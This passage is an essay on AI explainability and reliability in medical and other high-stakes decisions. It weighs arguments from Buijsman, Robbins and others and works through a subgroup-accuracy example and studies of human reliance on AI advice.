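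Some philosophers defend this attitude in medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes two of their arguments. In 2019, Alex John London pointed out that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. He argued that when doctors don't understand the underlying causes, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients whose diseases then go undiagnosed. In 2021, Durán and Jongsma argued that doctors are justified in trusting a system's recommended chemotherapy dose if the system is reliable.

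Durán's version of reliability requires more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test but would still fail his standard, because experts have good grounds to think that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives regulators a central role and answers an objection from Jocelyn Maclure. Maclure argues that opaque systems can't meet the standard of public reason, John Rawls's idea about the kinds of reasons that can justify political power to citizens. The paper argues that, at least for lower-risk medical systems, the state can give citizens good reasons for permitting their use, such as the results of rigorous tests, without knowing how the systems reach their outputs.

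That still leaves the question of whether to accept a particular output. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) imagines that the world's best heart surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. When a nurse asks why, someone replies that leaving it there was good because the world's best surgeon decided to.

The reply is absurd mainly because everyone already knows that surgeons shouldn't leave sponges in patients. If the surgeon had chosen between two kinds of stitch, and the nurse knew nothing about either, the surgeon's record would be quite a good reason to think she had chosen well. So the example shows that other evidence can defeat a good record, but not that the record is worthless when there is no such evidence.

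### When 95% means 70%

Suppose Tom's hospital has a model that predicts whether a patient would survive for five years after a transplant. In a test on 1,000 past patients, it was right 95% of the time. A tenth of them had the same rare disease as Tom, and the model did much worse for that group:

| | Patients | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With the disease** | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
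| **Without it** | 900 | 880 | 20 | 97.8% |
| **Everyone** | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The hospital can truthfully tell Tom that the model is right 95% of the time, which suggests a 5% risk of a mistake, but the risk for patients with his disease is 30%. They are a tenth of the patients but account for 60% of the mistakes.

The model may not even have learned anything about which patients survive. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients with the disease and 20 of the other 900 died within five years. A program that predicted survival for everybody would produce exactly the figures in the table.

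Once Tom knows about the 70%, he should rely on it instead of the 95%, because it comes from patients who are more like him. Using the model might still be sensible if doctors were right only 60% of the time about such patients, but the hospital would need to make that case, and the 95% wouldn't support it.

Tom also differs from most of the 100 in his age and other illnesses, so the hospital might look for patients who resemble him more closely. Closer matching leaves fewer patients to learn from, which weakens the evidence. Suppose the hospital finds ten, and the model was right about seven of them. Its accuracy is again 70%, but the standard 95% confidence interval now runs from about 35% to 93%, compared with about 60% to 79% for the 100 patients.

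A causal explanation can help here by showing which differences matter. It helped Yaojun in this way, because his blood disorder gave him a reason to doubt a prediction based on his vegan diet.

Researchers can find some of these problems without examining a model's internal workings. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* mentions that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues identified biases in a non-explainable system in 2019. That system used patients' expected medical costs to measure how much care they needed. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. It could predict costs accurately and still be wrong about need, so a good track record has to show accuracy about the outcome that matters.

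A record can also go out of date. Smart and colleagues describe how dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. This normally works, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. Similarly, a model can become unreliable when a hospital starts to treat different patients or buys new equipment, so someone has to keep checking that it still suits the people it serves.

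Smart and colleagues accept that a good record can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it can justify a serious decision about someone's life. A risk model might show that a certain share of 10,000 prisoners will be rearrested. It can't show why a particular prisoner would be one of them, and he can't get it to consider his particular circumstances. They think a morally justified decision has to be open to challenge, with somebody accountable for it, and they would use the model only within human procedures that ensure both.

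This is a good requirement, but people also rely on statistics about groups when they make such decisions, as a parole board does when it considers a prisoner's age and record. Unlike the model, the board can listen to the prisoner and change its mind because of something nobody had thought to record.

### Good reasons for an output reached on bad grounds

An obvious objection to justifying outputs without explaining them is that people can often find a good reason for an output that a system reached on bad grounds. Robbins imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look more balanced. The move could happen to be the best available, and so have a good justification, but nobody should take that player's advice about the next one.

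The bad grounds may not matter for a single output. Even if a model guessed the factors of 8,051, multiplication proves them correct. The grounds matter when people will rely on the same system again, as a hospital does each time it updates its queue. If a good argument for Tom's place today had nothing to do with how the system ranked him, it gives him no assurance about his place next month.

The hospital may also accept reasons too easily. Suppose ten considerations are relevant, and each is equally likely to favour either of two patients, independently of the others. Whichever patient the system prefers, the chance that at least one consideration supports that preference is 1,023 in 1,024. An administrator who starts from the output and looks for a reason to support it will nearly always find one.

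Choosing the considerations and their rough weights in advance would make this harder. Doctors could also rank some patients before seeing the system's queue, and the hospital could investigate any differences. Babic and colleagues make a related point about the flu outbreak. If the hospital responds to the racial imbalance by prioritising the poorest patients instead of the sickest, the overall numbers might balance. But the hospital should at least admit that it changed its policy and have a good reason for the change.

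### If we know the good reasons, why use the model?

Robbins raises a different problem, which he compares to the trap in Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*. Suppose a bank wants an explainable machine-learning model to decide on loans. An explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether the considerations it cites are acceptable. Most people would reject an explanation that cited an applicant's height and accept one that cited a low ratio of debt to savings. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, it could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

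The argument also seems to be a problem for Babic and colleagues, since people who can justify Tom's place must know what counts in favour of it. They reply that someone can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. For example, a law school might agree to select students only by their college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

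This is a good reply, but it gives little support to *opaque* models. With only two considerations, we could fit the weights in a readable formula. Opaque models are most useful for inputs such as scans, where nobody can list the relevant considerations in advance. Even then, people can often recognise a bad reason, as they did with the snow behind the wolves. So the catch is weaker than Robbins suggests, because checking a reason is often easier than thinking of it.

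Data also can't settle every weight. Records can show how a patient's age affects how long a transplanted kidney lasts, but someone at the hospital has to decide how many extra years for one patient would outweigh a longer wait for another, and defend that decision.

Robbins also considers a model that reveals a consideration nobody had thought of, such as an unusual eye colour that indicates a disease. He says researchers should test the connection and, if it holds up, add it to an ordinary program. The model would then be a source of hypotheses, which scientists would have to justify in the usual way.

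He argues that some decisions require an explanation, whoever makes the decision, and that people should use opaque models for the others. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He says it can't cause harm, because if it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it. But he acknowledges in a footnote that operators might stop looking for cases themselves.

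### Accurate models and the people who use them

That footnote describes a central problem in Buijsman's paper. He argues that even people who care only about results shouldn't judge a system by its accuracy alone, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision.

In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then saw the output of an AI system that was right 86% of the time, and could change their answers. They were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

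People can also rely on a system too much. In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those helped by an AI that was 85% accurate did worse and spent less time on the task than those whose AI was 75% accurate. A hospital that bought a more accurate model could therefore make worse decisions.

A reliabilist can accept all this and apply the standard to the whole procedure, including the people in it. A hospital would then test how often its doctors were right when they used the model, instead of how often the model was right alone. Buijsman agrees that if an opaque system still leads to better results under such a test, its results give no reason to object to it.

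He thinks explanations would usually help, but concedes that the common kinds, such as attributions and counterfactuals, have made little or no difference in most experiments. The maze experiments, where explanations made answers easy to check, are among the few exceptions. He suggests that the common kinds don't give people much understanding of a system. His case for better explanations therefore rests partly on methods that don't exist yet.

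The value of explanations is clearer when someone wants to correct a mistake. A patient who thinks his records are wrong only needs to see them, but one who accepts the facts and disputes the reasoning needs to know what it was. Developers can sometimes guess the reasoning from a pattern of errors, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but many mistakes are less obvious.

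Buijsman doesn't conclude that hospitals should avoid opaque models. He recommends keeping a model's output apart from the final decision, so that a person can explain the decision without explaining the model, and gives three examples:

- One system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they understand.
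- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a patient had further tests if either of them saw signs of cancer.
- An insurer lets an AI system approve claims but not reject them. An employee reviews every claim that the system doesn't approve, without its help.

These arrangements avoid many of the difficulties, but not all. If the insurer's system were slower to approve valid claims from one group of customers, those customers would wait longer for their money, and the employee's explanation would not reveal why.

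The insurer's approach wouldn't work for kidneys because they are scarce. Giving one to another patient makes Tom wait, so a hospital can't automate only the favourable decisions. But it could use the model only to estimate how long a transplanted kidney would last, then rank patients by a published rule that combined the estimate with need and waiting time. Doctors could defend the rule to Tom without explaining the model, and he could argue that it gave too little weight to his need. If he doubted the estimate, he would still have to ask how accurate the model was for patients with his disease.
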